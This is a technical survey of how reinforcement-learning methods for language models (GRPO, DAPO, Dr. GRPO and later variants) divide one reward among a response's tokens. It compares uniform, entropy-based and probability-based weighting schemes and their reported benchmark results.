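# Weighting tokens unequally or uniformly in reinforcement learning for language models

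## How one reward is spread over thousands of tokens

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, draws one and adds it to the text. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own output. The model writes complete answers, a scoring rule grades them, and an optimiser changes the model's parameters to make answers like the good ones more likely. Each answer gets only one grade, at the end, but the optimiser works on individual tokens, so every method of this kind needs a rule for sharing the grade among them. The simplest rule gives each token the same share.

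The older terms of reinforcement learning carry over fairly directly to language models. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) define the state as the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, the action as the next token, and the policy as the model itself, treated as a rule for picking that token. Only the policy is random, because the next state is just the old text with the chosen token added. One complete answer, including its reasoning, is called a response (papers also write "rollout", "sample" or "completion").

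The source of the reward varies, but here a program checks whether the final answer is right, by comparing a number with the known solution or by running tests on code. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in *Tülu 3*. In their version, a correct response receives a fixed reward and any other response receives zero. Because the reward depends only on the final answer, a lucky guess gets as much as a sound derivation, and a long derivation that goes wrong only in its last line gets nothing.

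The responses are also long. In the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) puts the length of a response at around 500 tokens for a school-level maths question and 10,000 to 30,000 or more for a hard competition problem. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest. Agents that browse or write software over many turns run past 100,000. In these long runs, an early wrong tool call can receive the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. Zhang calls sharing the reward equally "a crude approximation" that still works for shorter responses.

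### From one score to a push on every token

Equal shares look arbitrary, but they follow from the basic mathematics. Write $x$ for the prompt, $o = (o_1, \dots, o_T)$ for a response of $T$ tokens, $R(o)$ for its reward, and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy with parameters $\theta$. Training tries to raise the expected reward. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum, and the gradient of the expected reward becomes

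$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[R(o)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(o)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R(o)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid x, o_{<t})\Big].$$

The first step uses the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, and the second splits the log-probability of the response into a sum over its tokens. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* works through the derivation in detail. In each term, the gradient of the log-probability points in the direction in parameter space that makes the token more likely in its context, and the number multiplying it sets how far to move and whether to move in that direction or the opposite one.

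In practice that number is an advantage $A$, the reward minus a baseline, which measures how much better or worse the response did than expected:

$$g = \sum_{t=1}^{T} A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid x, o_{<t}).$$

Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the token drawn does not change the average gradient. At any position, the gradients of the log-probabilities average to zero over the tokens the model might draw, and so does any constant multiple of them. This is also the best argument for giving every token an equal share of the reward, because if the choice at some position does not affect the outcome, the updates to the alternatives there cancel over enough samples. But with perhaps sixteen responses to a prompt and thousands of tokens in each, there may be too few samples for them to cancel.

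Earlier practice did distinguish between tokens. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind much of the early work on training from human feedback, uses a second network, the value model, to predict from each point in the text how well the response will turn out. Each token then gets its own advantage. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no value model. The paper's stated reasons were the memory and compute needed for a value model, which is typically about as large as the model being trained, and doubt about whether it can be accurate at every token when the reward comes only at the last one.

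GRPO draws a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares them with each other:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

All tokens of response $i$ receive $\hat{A}_i$. (The same work also describes a variant in which a separate model scores each reasoning step, so that the advantage changes from step to step.)

If one of four responses to a prompt is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct response gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. If the correct response has 5,000 tokens, the update multiplies each token's gradient by +1.73, whether the token is part of the key step or just a closing bracket. Rewards of +1 and −1 in place of 1 and 0 give the same advantages, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard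 deviation removes the shift and the change in scale.

*Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of the advantage. When $k$ of $G$ responses are correct, each correct one gets $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and each wrong one gets $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. If one response in sixteen is correct, each of its tokens gets +3.87 and each token in the other fifteen gets −0.26. An even split gives +1 and −1. If all sixteen are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

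### The objective, and where a weight would go

Most of the experiments on token weights start from DAPO, a revision of GRPO. *DAPO* (2025) came with open code and data, and took a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to 50% on the 2024 AIME, where plain GRPO had reached 30%. Its objective, with one added symbol, is

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\bigg[\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i} \sum_{t} w_{i,t}\, \min\Big(r_{i,t}\,\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}\big(r_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\, 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}\big)\,\hat{A}_i\Big)\bigg],$$

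$$r_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}.$$

The sums run over the responses $i$ in a group and the tokens $t$ in each response. $N$ is the number of tokens in the whole group, $s_{i,t}$ is the prompt plus the response up to token $t$, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that wrote the responses. The added symbol $w_{i,t}$ is the weight of token $t$ in response $i$, which equals one for every token in DAPO. DAPO also discards prompts whose responses are all correct or all incorrect and draws others until the batch is full.

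The importance ratio $r_{i,t}$ is a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. It is needed because training makes several updates from each batch of samples. In the *DAPO* runs, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 512 prompts, and the optimiser made 16 updates from those 8,192 responses. From the second update on, the model being trained differs slightly from the one that wrote the responses. On the first update every ratio is 1, and since $\nabla r = r\,\nabla \log \pi$, the gradient of each term is exactly $\hat{A}_i$ times the gradient of the token's log-probability, as in the plain policy gradient.

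Clipping limits how far one batch can move a token's probability. It uses the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the model drew it. *DAPO* sets the bounds at 0.2 below 1 and 0.28 above, so a token in a correct response loses its gradient once its ratio passes 1.28. For a token drawn at a probability of 0.10, this happens above 0.128. A token in a wrong response loses its gradient once its ratio falls below 0.80. A token whose probability has moved against its advantage keeps its gradient however far it has moved. In practice, clipping therefore acts as a kind of zero-or-one weight that depends on how far a token's probability has moved in the current batch, and its bounds affect likely and unlikely tokens differently.

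A non-negative $w_{i,t}$ has the same effect whether it multiplies the minimum or the advantage inside it. The simplest choice is a hard mask, which gives selected tokens a weight of one and the rest a weight of zero. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares DAPO with a version that keeps only the most uncertain tokens, and the two formulas differ only by such a mask in the position of $w_{i,t}$. The denominator in the masked formula still counts every token, so a mask that keeps a fifth of the tokens leaves a fifth as many terms in the sum but doesn't change the number it is divided by.

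### What "uniform" averages over

Even when every $w_{i,t}$ is one, the fraction in front of the double sum affects how much each token counts. GRPO averages within each response and then across responses, which gives every response equal weight, so each token in a long response counts for less. DAPO instead sums over all the tokens and divides by their total number. This weights tokens equally, so long responses count for more. *ARLArena* (2026), which covers training for agents, lists these as the two most common choices.

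Suppose a batch holds one correct response of 100 tokens and one wrong response of 400, with advantages of +1 and −1. The table gives the coefficient on each token's gradient before clipping. It also includes the rule that later papers call Dr. GRPO, which divides every response by the same constant, here 1,000. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed this rule in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*.

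| Averaging rule | Each token of the correct response | Each token of the wrong response | Sum over the correct response | Sum over the wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within each response first (GRPO) | +0.005 | −0.00125 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Over all tokens (DAPO) | +0.002 | −0.002 | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| Fixed constant (Dr. GRPO) | +0.0005 | −0.0005 | +0.05 | −0.2 |

Under GRPO's rule, a token in the wrong response carries a quarter of the weight of a token in the correct one. If the wrong response were 4,000 tokens long, it would be a fortieth. Liu and colleagues argue that this teaches the model to write shorter correct responses and longer wrong ones, and that it may account for part of the growth in response length that others had read as a sign of deeper reasoning. They found the same division by length in all the popular open-source PPO implementations they examined, although the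 PPO formula does not contain it, and guess that it was carried over from pretraining code. Their method also drops the standard deviation from the advantage. In the example of four responses, this changes the advantages from +1.73 and −0.58 to +0.75 and −0.25. The ratio stays at three to one, so the change affects only how much each prompt counts relative to the others.

*DAPO* reports that overlong responses often contained gibberish and repetition, and that averaging within each response penalised those patterns too weakly. However, there is little evidence that pooling tokens across responses improves accuracy. In a series of runs that added one technique after another, pooling moved the AIME score from 41 to 42. The paper's case for pooling rests more on stable training and healthier growth in response length.

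Pooling has its own bias. In the second row of the table, the push away from the wrong response is four times the push towards the right one. Huang and colleagues show that for right-or-wrong rewards, the balance between the two pushes scales with the average lengths of the wrong and right responses. Wrong responses were systematically longer in their runs, so the push away from them was stronger. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), a framework for training agents, reports that this imbalance can make the later stages of training unstable when a batch contains many long wrong responses.

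Huang and colleagues trained two Qwen models on two sets of maths problems and changed only the averaging. Neither averaging within responses nor pooling tokens across responses won throughout. Their best average accuracies during training differed by at most 1.3 percentage points in any of the four settings. The gaps were somewhat wider at the last step. On one dataset, averaging within responses ended 2.7 points ahead for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, while pooling ended 1.2 points ahead for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math. Huang and colleagues think the results differ because pooling helps when response lengths vary a great deal but hurts when wrong responses are much longer than right ones. They propose pooling tokens separately among the right and the wrong responses, then combining the two averages in proportion to the number of responses in each group. That rule had the best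 final accuracy in three of the four settings, by 0.3 to 2.1 points. Changing only the denominator of the average can therefore gain about as much as a token weight that beats "uniform" by a point.

Some training code adds up gradients from several small batches before each update, and Lambert warns that this can flip the balance between short and long responses. With agents, one run can reach the optimiser as several separate training samples. Averaging within each sample first then gives more weight to runs that happened to be split into more samples. *Agent Lightning v1.0* therefore favours pooling all the tokens of a run and then averaging over runs.

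These rules all move weight between responses, but every token within a response still has the same coefficient. GRPO, DAPO and Dr. GRPO are uniform in this sense.

### Uncertain positions and unlikely tokens

Most proposals to treat tokens differently rely on one of two numbers the model already produces. Papers often conflate the two under words such as "confidence".

Token entropy measures how undecided the model is at a position, before it draws anything. If the model gives the $V$ tokens of its vocabulary probabilities $p_{t,1}, \dots, p_{t,V}$ at position $t$, then

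$$H_t = -\sum_{j=1}^{V} p_{t,j} \ln p_{t,j},$$

in units called nats. Token probability is the probability of the one token the model then drew. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, are explicit that entropy belongs to the distribution at a position and to no particular token, so the same word can have high entropy in one place and low entropy in another. Liu and colleagues, in their work on heterogeneous tokens, found this to be common: many high-entropy tokens had low-entropy twins with the same word stem.

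A sampled token with a probability of 0.01 can be a rare draw at a position where the model strongly favours another token, or an ordinary draw where many tokens are equally likely. If the model gives two tokens probabilities of 99% and 1%, the entropy at that position is 0.056 nats, whichever token it draws. If it gives a hundred tokens 1% each, the entropy is 4.6 nats.

Entropy and token probability also behave differently as weights. Suppose a model gives "so" a probability of 80% and "thus" 20%, the choice doesn't affect the answer, and responses that reach this point tend to have a positive advantage. With equal weights, the pushes towards the two words cancel on average. They still cancel with a weight based on entropy, because it scales both pushes by the same factor. A weight that favours improbable tokens moves the two probabilities closer together, while one that favours probable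 tokens makes "so" even more likely.

Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B work through problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME in its thinking mode, at a sampling temperature of 1.0, and computed the entropy at more than a million token positions. At 50.64% of them, the entropy was below 0.01 nats. For a choice between two tokens, that means a split more lopsided than about 99.87 to 0.13. The most uncertain fifth had entropies above 0.672 nats, which is roughly a 60/40 choice or more uncertain. In a response of 20,000 tokens with these proportions, about 10,000 tokens would be nearly certain and about 4,000 would be highly uncertain. These figures come from one model on one kind of problem, and they would change with the temperature.

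Among tokens that occurred more than a hundred times, those with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus", "since" and "suppose", which connect one stretch of reasoning to the next or start a new one. Those with the lowest were word endings, fragments of code and pieces of mathematical expressions. A token drawn at a low-entropy position is a confident token. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy ones forking tokens because they think a different choice there could have changed the direction of the reasoning. That is often true, but entropy can also be high when the choice is between synonyms such as "so" and "thus", and entropy alone does not distinguish the two cases.

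Measuring the difference directly is possible in principle. Zhang defines a token's credit as the expected difference in reward between that token and a reference alternative, starting from the same state and continuing in the same way. Estimating this with ten continuations from each position in a 20,000-token response would require 200,000 continuations, not counting those for the alternative tokens. Entropy and token probability take almost no compute by comparison, which largely explains why so many methods use them. Uniform weighting gives half of the response's total weight to its 10,000 near-forced tokens. This raises the question of whether weights should differ between tokens and, if so, by what rule.

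## Why equal weights do not give tokens equal influence

A uniform weight multiplies every token's gradient by the same number, but the gradients differ greatly in magnitude. A token's influence on the update depends on its weight times the magnitude of its gradient, so some tokens in a response change the model far more than others even when every weight is one.

The difference arises at the last step of the network. Before drawing a token, the model computes a score for each entry in its vocabulary, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_V$ into probabilities $p_j = e^{z_j} / \sum_m e^{z_m}$. If the model then draws token $k$, its log-probability is $z_k - \log \sum_m e^{z_m}$. The derivative of this with respect to $z_k$ is $1 - p_k$, and with respect to any other logit $z_j$ it is $-p_j$. In vector form,

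$$\nabla_z \log p_k = e_k - p,$$

where $e_k$ is the one-hot vector, with a one in place $k$ and zeros elsewhere, and $p$ is the vector of probabilities. Its squared length is

$$\|e_k - p\|^2 = (1-p_k)^2 + \sum_{j \neq k} p_j^2 = 1 - 2p_k + \sum_j p_j^2.$$

*Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) derives this formula and calls the last sum the collision probability, because it is the chance that two independent draws give the same token.

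With only two possible tokens, the logit gradient has length $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p_k)$, where $p_k$ is the probability of the sampled token. The length is 1.13 for a token sampled at a probability of 0.2 and 0.014 for one sampled at 0.99, an 80-fold difference. If the remaining probability is spread over many tokens, the length falls towards $1-p_k$. A token with a probability of 1% has a longer gradient when one other token has the remaining 99% (1.40) than when it is one of a hundred equally likely tokens (0.995). The gradient is longest when the model samples an unlikely token at a position where it was confident of a different one.

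Averaging the squared length over the tokens the model might draw gives a simpler result, which *DEEPO* (2026) proves in a few lines:

$$\sum_k p_k \Big(1 - 2p_k + \sum_j p_j^2\Big) = 1 - \sum_j p_j^2.$$

The expected squared length is 0.48 for a 60/40 choice and 0.02 for a 99/1 choice. In the 99/1 case, 99% of that average comes from the one draw in a hundred that picks the unlikely token. The average can never exceed $1 - e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the token entropy, so it is below 0.01 wherever the entropy is below 0.01 nats. In the earlier example of a 20,000-token response, about 10,000 tokens are nearly certain and 4,000 are highly uncertain. The expected squared lengths of the nearly certain tokens add up to less than 100, while those of the highly uncertain tokens would add up to 1,920 if they were all 60/40 choices.

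Confident tokens are thus more numerous, but each rare token has a larger gradient. Small pushes in the same direction add up, so the number of confident tokens can matter, but only when it is very large. Even if their gradients all point the same way, ten thousand tokens drawn at a probability of 0.999 have a combined gradient length of about 14, which a dozen tokens drawn at 0.2 can match. *How to Allocate, How to Learn?* (2026) uses this to argue for strengthening the push on confident tokens in correct responses.

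### What the rare tokens do to the others

These lengths refer to the logits, while training changes the parameters, which all tokens share. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, extend the result to the rest of the network. Let $\omega$ be the coefficient on a token's gradient, which is roughly the importance ratio times the advantage, or zero if clipping applies. Assume also that layer $j$ stretches any signal passing back through it by a factor between $c_j$ and $d_j$. The gradient with respect to the activations of layer $\ell$, out of $L$ layers, then has a length between

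$$\prod_{j=\ell+1}^{L} c_j\, |\omega| \sqrt{\tfrac{V}{V-1}}\,(1-p_k) \quad\text{and}\quad \prod_{j=\ell+1}^{L} d_j\, |\omega| \sqrt{2}\,(1-p_k).$$

Both bounds are proportional to $1-p_k$, but the upper bound can be far larger than the lower one. If $d_j$ were twice $c_j$ in each of 28 layers, the upper bound would be about 380 million times the lower one. The proof therefore doesn't establish that parameter gradients shrink in proportion to $1-p_k$. Better evidence comes from GRPO training of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, where the measured gradient over all parameters was roughly proportional to $1-p_k$.

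Yang and colleagues then tested how this affects an update. They sorted the tokens of a batch into four groups by probability, from below 0.25 to above 0.75, and compared the changes in probability after a normal update with those after updates that used only one group. Updating on only the lowest group closely reproduced the pattern of the full update, while updating on only the highest group gave a very different pattern. Even the likely tokens' probabilities changed more when the update used only the unlikely tokens than when it used only the likely ones. The test used plain gradient descent, whereas the training runs used a version of Adam, an optimiser that rescales the summed gradient for each parameter. This shouldn't change the conclusion much, because the rescaling doesn't change each group's share of the sum.

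An update should make tokens with a positive advantage more likely. The fraction that did become more likely fell as token probability rose, and it was slightly under half for tokens above 0.75, which make up most of the text in a correct response. This count ignores the size of each change, and a token at 0.999 has almost no room to rise, so many of the changes in the wrong direction may have been tiny. Still, together with the one-group updates, it is good evidence that the gradients of low-probability tokens also affect the probabilities of high-probability ones.

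### Turning the unlikely tokens down

The simpler of the two remedies that Yang and colleagues propose, Advantage Reweighting, multiplies the advantage by a weight that rises with the probability of the drawn token:

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \big[\alpha\, p_{i,t} + (1-\alpha)\big]\,\hat{A}_i.$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, the weight rises from 0.7 for the least probable tokens to 1 for tokens with probability 1. This is a mild correction that reduces the gap between tokens sampled at probabilities 0.2 and 0.99 from 80-fold to about 61-fold. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the setting for mathematics, the gap is still 74-fold. If the method works, it does so while leaving most of the imbalance in place.

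When the advantage is positive, this weight, like any that favours probable tokens, also makes the more likely of two synonyms even more likely. At an advantage of $+1$, the average push on the logit of token $k$ is $\alpha\, p_k (p_k - \sum_j p_j^2)$, which is positive for the most likely token and negative for unlikely ones. A negative advantage reverses the push, so the net effect depends on the balance of positive and negative advantages at that position.

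Low-Probability Token Isolation, or Lopti, keeps the weights equal and changes the order of the updates. It splits the batch at a probability of 0.5 and updates the model on the unlikely tokens first, then on the likely ones. The first update wrongly lowers the probability of some likely tokens in correct responses. This makes their gradients larger, so the second update corrects them more strongly than the other likely tokens. When Yang and colleagues reversed the order, the model did much worse than under plain GRPO, and training collapsed after the fourth epoch. Lopti makes each training step 40 to 45% longer, while Advantage Reweighting adds almost no time.

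The main test was Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles in which each inhabitant either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out who is who. Training used a mix of puzzles with three to seven inhabitants. On a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, accuracy rose from 0.39 with GRPO alone to 0.53 with Advantage Reweighting, 0.54 with Lopti and 0.57 with both, which are relative gains of 35.9%, 38.5% and 46.2%. The gains were largest on puzzles with many inhabitants, where correct responses are scarce. With REINFORCE++, a related algorithm that doesn't compare responses within a group, using both methods raised the same model's accuracy from 0.23 to 0.41 and a 7-billion-parameter model's from 0.56 to 0.79.

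The gains in mathematics were much smaller. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on two problem sets. Advantage Reweighting raised the average score from 38.98% to 40.01% on one and from 39.83% to 41.09% on the other, while Lopti raised it by 0.6 and 0.8 points. Combining the methods did not help further. On the first problem set, average accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about two points with either method. All the runs used a single random seed.

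Two later groups compared Advantage Reweighting with their own baselines. *Which Tokens Matter?* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used the released code on Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, and the method scored 0.2 to 0.3 points below plain GRPO each time. *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) averaged three runs per method and found gains over GRPO of 1.0, 1.1 and 0.2 points on three models. These results suggest that the method improves mathematics scores by roughly zero to one point. The logic-puzzle gains are too large to dismiss as noise, but no paper in this group has repeated them on another kind of task.

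The results also depend on the settings. On the puzzles, $\alpha$ worked between 0.2 and 0.3 and the Lopti threshold between 0.3 and 0.5. Values outside those ranges could perform worse than plain GRPO. The best $\alpha$ was 0.1 for mathematics, and also for the puzzles when REINFORCE++ replaced GRPO.

Confident tokens can matter to training even though their gradients are small. When Yang and colleagues masked the high-probability tokens on the puzzles, GRPO's performance dropped sharply. Lv, Zheng and colleagues similarly found that keeping only tokens with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 lowered accuracy in mathematics. It fell below plain GRPO by 0.8 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 2.4 at 3 billion and 2.9 at 7 billion. Their mask also removes the least probable tokens, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the confident ones, but it shows that selecting tokens by probability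 alone can discard useful ones at either the high or the low end.

### Selecting by the size of the gradient

By 2026, two methods with reported gains seemed to contradict each other. The 80/20 mask of Wang and colleagues trains only on the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy, where the model is most uncertain and often samples unlikely tokens, while Advantage Reweighting gives unlikely tokens less weight. Several groups responded by combining entropy with another property of the token.

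Lv, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *GMTS*, argue that the entropy mask works because high-entropy tokens tend to have long gradients, and that it would work better if it took account of everything else that scales a gradient. Their method, gradient magnitude-based token selection, gives each token the score

$$\delta_{i,t} = \big| H_{i,t}\; \omega_{i,t} \big|,$$

and trains on the 20% of tokens with the highest scores. The coefficient $\omega_{i,t}$ brings in the advantage and sets the score to zero for tokens that clipping has already removed. When one response in sixteen is correct (advantages of +3.87 and −0.26), a token in the correct response with an entropy of 0.1 scores as high as a token in a wrong response with an entropy of 1.5. GMTS therefore shifts weight between responses as well as within them, towards whichever outcome is rarer for that prompt.

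Entropy stands in here for the gradient of the log-probability. The justification is a limit: as the probability of the drawn token approaches one, the ratio between the logarithm of the gradient's length and the logarithm of the entropy approaches one. This covers most tokens, but it leaves out the rare draw at a confident position. A token drawn at 1% where its rival had 99% has one of the longest possible gradients, and its entropy is only 0.056 nats, so GMTS would normally discard it. The method selects tokens whose gradients are long on average and ignores the most extreme individual ones. (The exact length of the logit gradient would be about as cheap to compute as the entropy, since it needs only the token's probability and the sum of squares.)

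GMTS beat the entropy mask in every main comparison and also beat uniform weighting of all tokens, though often only slightly. Its margin over uniform weighting was 0.4 to 2.4 points on mathematics across five combinations of model and algorithm, 0.3 to 1.0 points on code, and 0.7 to 2.1 points on commonsense questions. Lv and colleagues used one fixed seed. For the largest model, which had the widest margin, they took the baseline figures from earlier work by Wang and colleagues and used a different limit on response length in their own run.

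Two more of their tests bear on whether gradient size measures a token's value. In the first, which used DAPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy hardly depended on the fraction of tokens kept. GMTS scored between 40.83% and 41.56% whether it kept 10%, 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the tokens, and uniform weighting scored 41.06%. In the second, the same model trained only on the 80% of tokens that GMTS ranked lowest. Its accuracy rose from 13.03% to 34.73%, which is well below 41.06% but still about three quarters of the improvement from uniform weighting.

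### Surprise relative to expectation

The Relative Surprisal Index of Lv, Zheng and colleagues uses the probability of the drawn token as well as the entropy. The surprisal of a token is $-\log p$, and entropy is the average surprisal at a position. The index compares the two:

$$\mathrm{RSI} = 1 + \frac{\log p_k}{H} = 1 - \frac{\text{surprisal}}{\text{entropy}}.$$

The index averages zero over the tokens the model might draw. It approaches 1 for a token that was almost certain and becomes strongly negative for one much less likely than expected at that position. The method keeps tokens whose index lies between −6 and an upper bound of 0.95, 0.9 or 0.8, depending on model size, and masks the rest. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, it keeps both. If the probabilities are 99% and 1%, the unlikely token has an index of −81 and is masked. The likely token has an index of 0.82 and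 is kept only when the upper bound is 0.95 or 0.9.

If the logit of the drawn token rises slightly, the logarithm of the gradient's length changes at a rate of $-p_k$ and the logarithm of the entropy changes at a rate of $-p_k \cdot \mathrm{RSI}$, so the ratio of the first rate to the second is exactly $1/\mathrm{RSI}$. This ratio compares how sensitive the gradient's length and the entropy are to the same change in the logit. It gives no reason to expect that tokens with an index near zero are better to train on, so that claim has to rest on the experiments.

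In those experiments, average accuracy on two families of competition problems rose from 12.15% to 14.25% at 1.5 billion parameters, from 18.53% to 21.83% at 3 billion and from 29.05% to 31.24% at 7 billion. These figures use the upper bound that scored best on the same problems at each size. Using any single upper bound for all three sizes gives an average gain of 1.2 to 1.3 points, about half as much. At 3 billion parameters, removing the upper bound lowered accuracy to 19.14%, and removing the lower bound lowered it to 18.45%, about the same as with plain GRPO.

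At 1.5 billion parameters, removing the upper bound lowered accuracy from 14.25% to 12.64%, which is odd given how little gradient the masked tokens have. With two options, an index above 0.95 requires a probability within about six billionths of one. Even with fifty equally likely alternatives, the probability must be within about three ten-millionths of one. Such tokens have practically no gradient, so masking them can barely change the sum. One possible explanation for the drop is that the method averages over the kept tokens of each response, so masking near-certain tokens raises the weight of the others by an amount that varies between responses. Another is chance, since these runs also used a single seed.

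### When a rare token in a correct answer is noise

Sampling from the full vocabulary occasionally produces a stray word. If the model recovers and answers correctly, uniform weighting reinforces the stray word along with the reasoning. Lou and colleagues show a response to a geometry problem that broke off into corrupted formulas, some Korean text and the word "Daisy", then restated the problem and gave the right answer. Every token in it had an advantage of +2.65. The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 mark local errors in the positively rewarded responses of a small Qwen3 model over its first 50 updates, and it marked between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens at each checkpoint. They don't give the total number of tokens, so the rate of such errors is unclear.

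Liu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *STAPO* that masking every rare token in correct responses made the model's entropy collapse. Reinforcing a rare token flattens the distribution at that position, so these tokens help keep alternatives available. STAPO instead masks a token in a correct response only if its probability is below a fixed threshold and the entropy at its position is among the lowest for rare tokens in the batch. This affects about 0.01% of tokens, or two in a response of 20,000. Liu and colleagues report an average improvement of 11.49% over their baselines when they sample test answers from the full distribution, but only 3.73% when they sample at a lower temperature and cut off the tail. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from the trained model producing fewer stray tokens at test time, which ordinary sampling settings can also achieve.

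Tail-aware credit calibration, or TACO, the method of Lou and colleagues, replaces the mask with a gradual reduction. Its tail-risk score compares a token's surprisal with the entropy by subtraction:

$$\rho = \log \alpha - H - \log p_k.$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, the score is positive when the token's probability is less than a hundredth of $e^{-H}$, which is roughly the probability of a typical token at that position. The weight is then

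$$w = 1 - \lambda\,(1 - e^{-\rho}) \quad \text{if } \rho > 0, \qquad w = 1 \text{ otherwise},$$

with $\lambda = 0.9$, so it never falls below 0.1. It applies only where the advantage is positive, and wrong responses keep their full penalty.

The table compares the rules for five tokens, each in a correct response with an advantage of 1. Because the Relative Surprisal Index uses a ratio, it is much stricter than TACO at positions where the model is confident. At such a position, it rejects a token with a probability of 1% that TACO leaves unchanged.

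| Token drawn | Length of logit gradient | Advantage Reweighting, α = 0.3 | GMTS score | Relative Surprisal Index | TACO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 99% option of a 99/1 choice | 0.014 | 0.997 | 0.056 | 0.82 | 1 |
| The 1% option of a 99/1 choice | 1.40 | 0.703 | 0.056 | −81 | 1 |
| The 0.1% option of a 99.9/0.1 choice | 1.41 | 0.700 | 0.008 | −873 | 0.19 |
| The 20% option of an 80/20 choice | 1.13 | 0.760 | 0.50 | −2.2 | 1 |
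| One of a hundred equal options | 0.995 | 0.703 | 4.6 | 0 | 1 |

TACO has the most careful evidence among these methods. Lou and colleagues trained four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, three times each, and tested them on mathematics and science questions. TACO's average accuracy was higher than GRPO's by 3.2, 3.2, 2.2 and 2.6 points, with standard deviations between runs of 0.3 to 0.6. In the same comparison, STAPO gained 0.7 to 1.1 points on the three models it was tried on. When Lou and colleagues doubled the length of training on the two smaller models, GRPO's accuracy on AIME 2024 levelled off and then declined, while TACO's kept rising.

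The ablations on the smallest model also support the form of the rule. The full method scored 31.70%, compared with 29.80% when the weight used only the token's probability and 28.53% when it used only the entropy. Setting the credit of risky tokens to zero gave 29.13%, which suggests that some of them are worth reinforcing. Reducing the credit of randomly chosen tokens at the same rate and strength gave 27.03%, so the gain does not come from simply weakening the positive updates. With a threshold ten times looser ($\alpha = 0.1$), performance deteriorated early in training.

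### The case for protecting rare tokens

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) raise the opposite concern in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*. They found that GRPO gradually stops the model from sampling words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", which can open a new line of reasoning, when their probability is low. The model still uses these words, but mainly as fixed habits of phrasing where it is already confident of them. The suppression happens mainly in wrong responses, where GRPO penalizes every token whether or not it contributed to the error.

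Their method, Lp-Reg, leaves the ordinary advantages unchanged and adds a term that discourages the model from eliminating certain tokens. The term applies to a token only if it is among the least likely 1% in the batch (0.5% for the larger of their two models), belongs to a response with a negative advantage, and is more than 2% as likely as the most likely token at that position. The last condition filters out noise. The method builds a reference distribution by removing every token that fails this condition and rescaling the probabilities of the rest, then penalises the model for moving away from it. The penalty grows steeply as the probability of a remaining token approaches zero.

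On Qwen3-14B-Base, Lp-Reg averaged 60.17% over five mathematics benchmarks, against 57.43% for GRPO and 57.51% for the entropy mask. On Qwen2.5-32B, it scored 52.54% against GRPO's 48.56%. These runs made one update per batch of samples. With eight, Lp-Reg still beat GRPO but scored slightly below the best competing method on both models. Each figure is the best score during a run, which favors methods whose accuracy fluctuates. A longer run on Qwen2.5-32B stayed stable for 3,000 steps. The later conference version, *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2026), reports relative gains of 3.06% to 7.98% across more model families and subjects.

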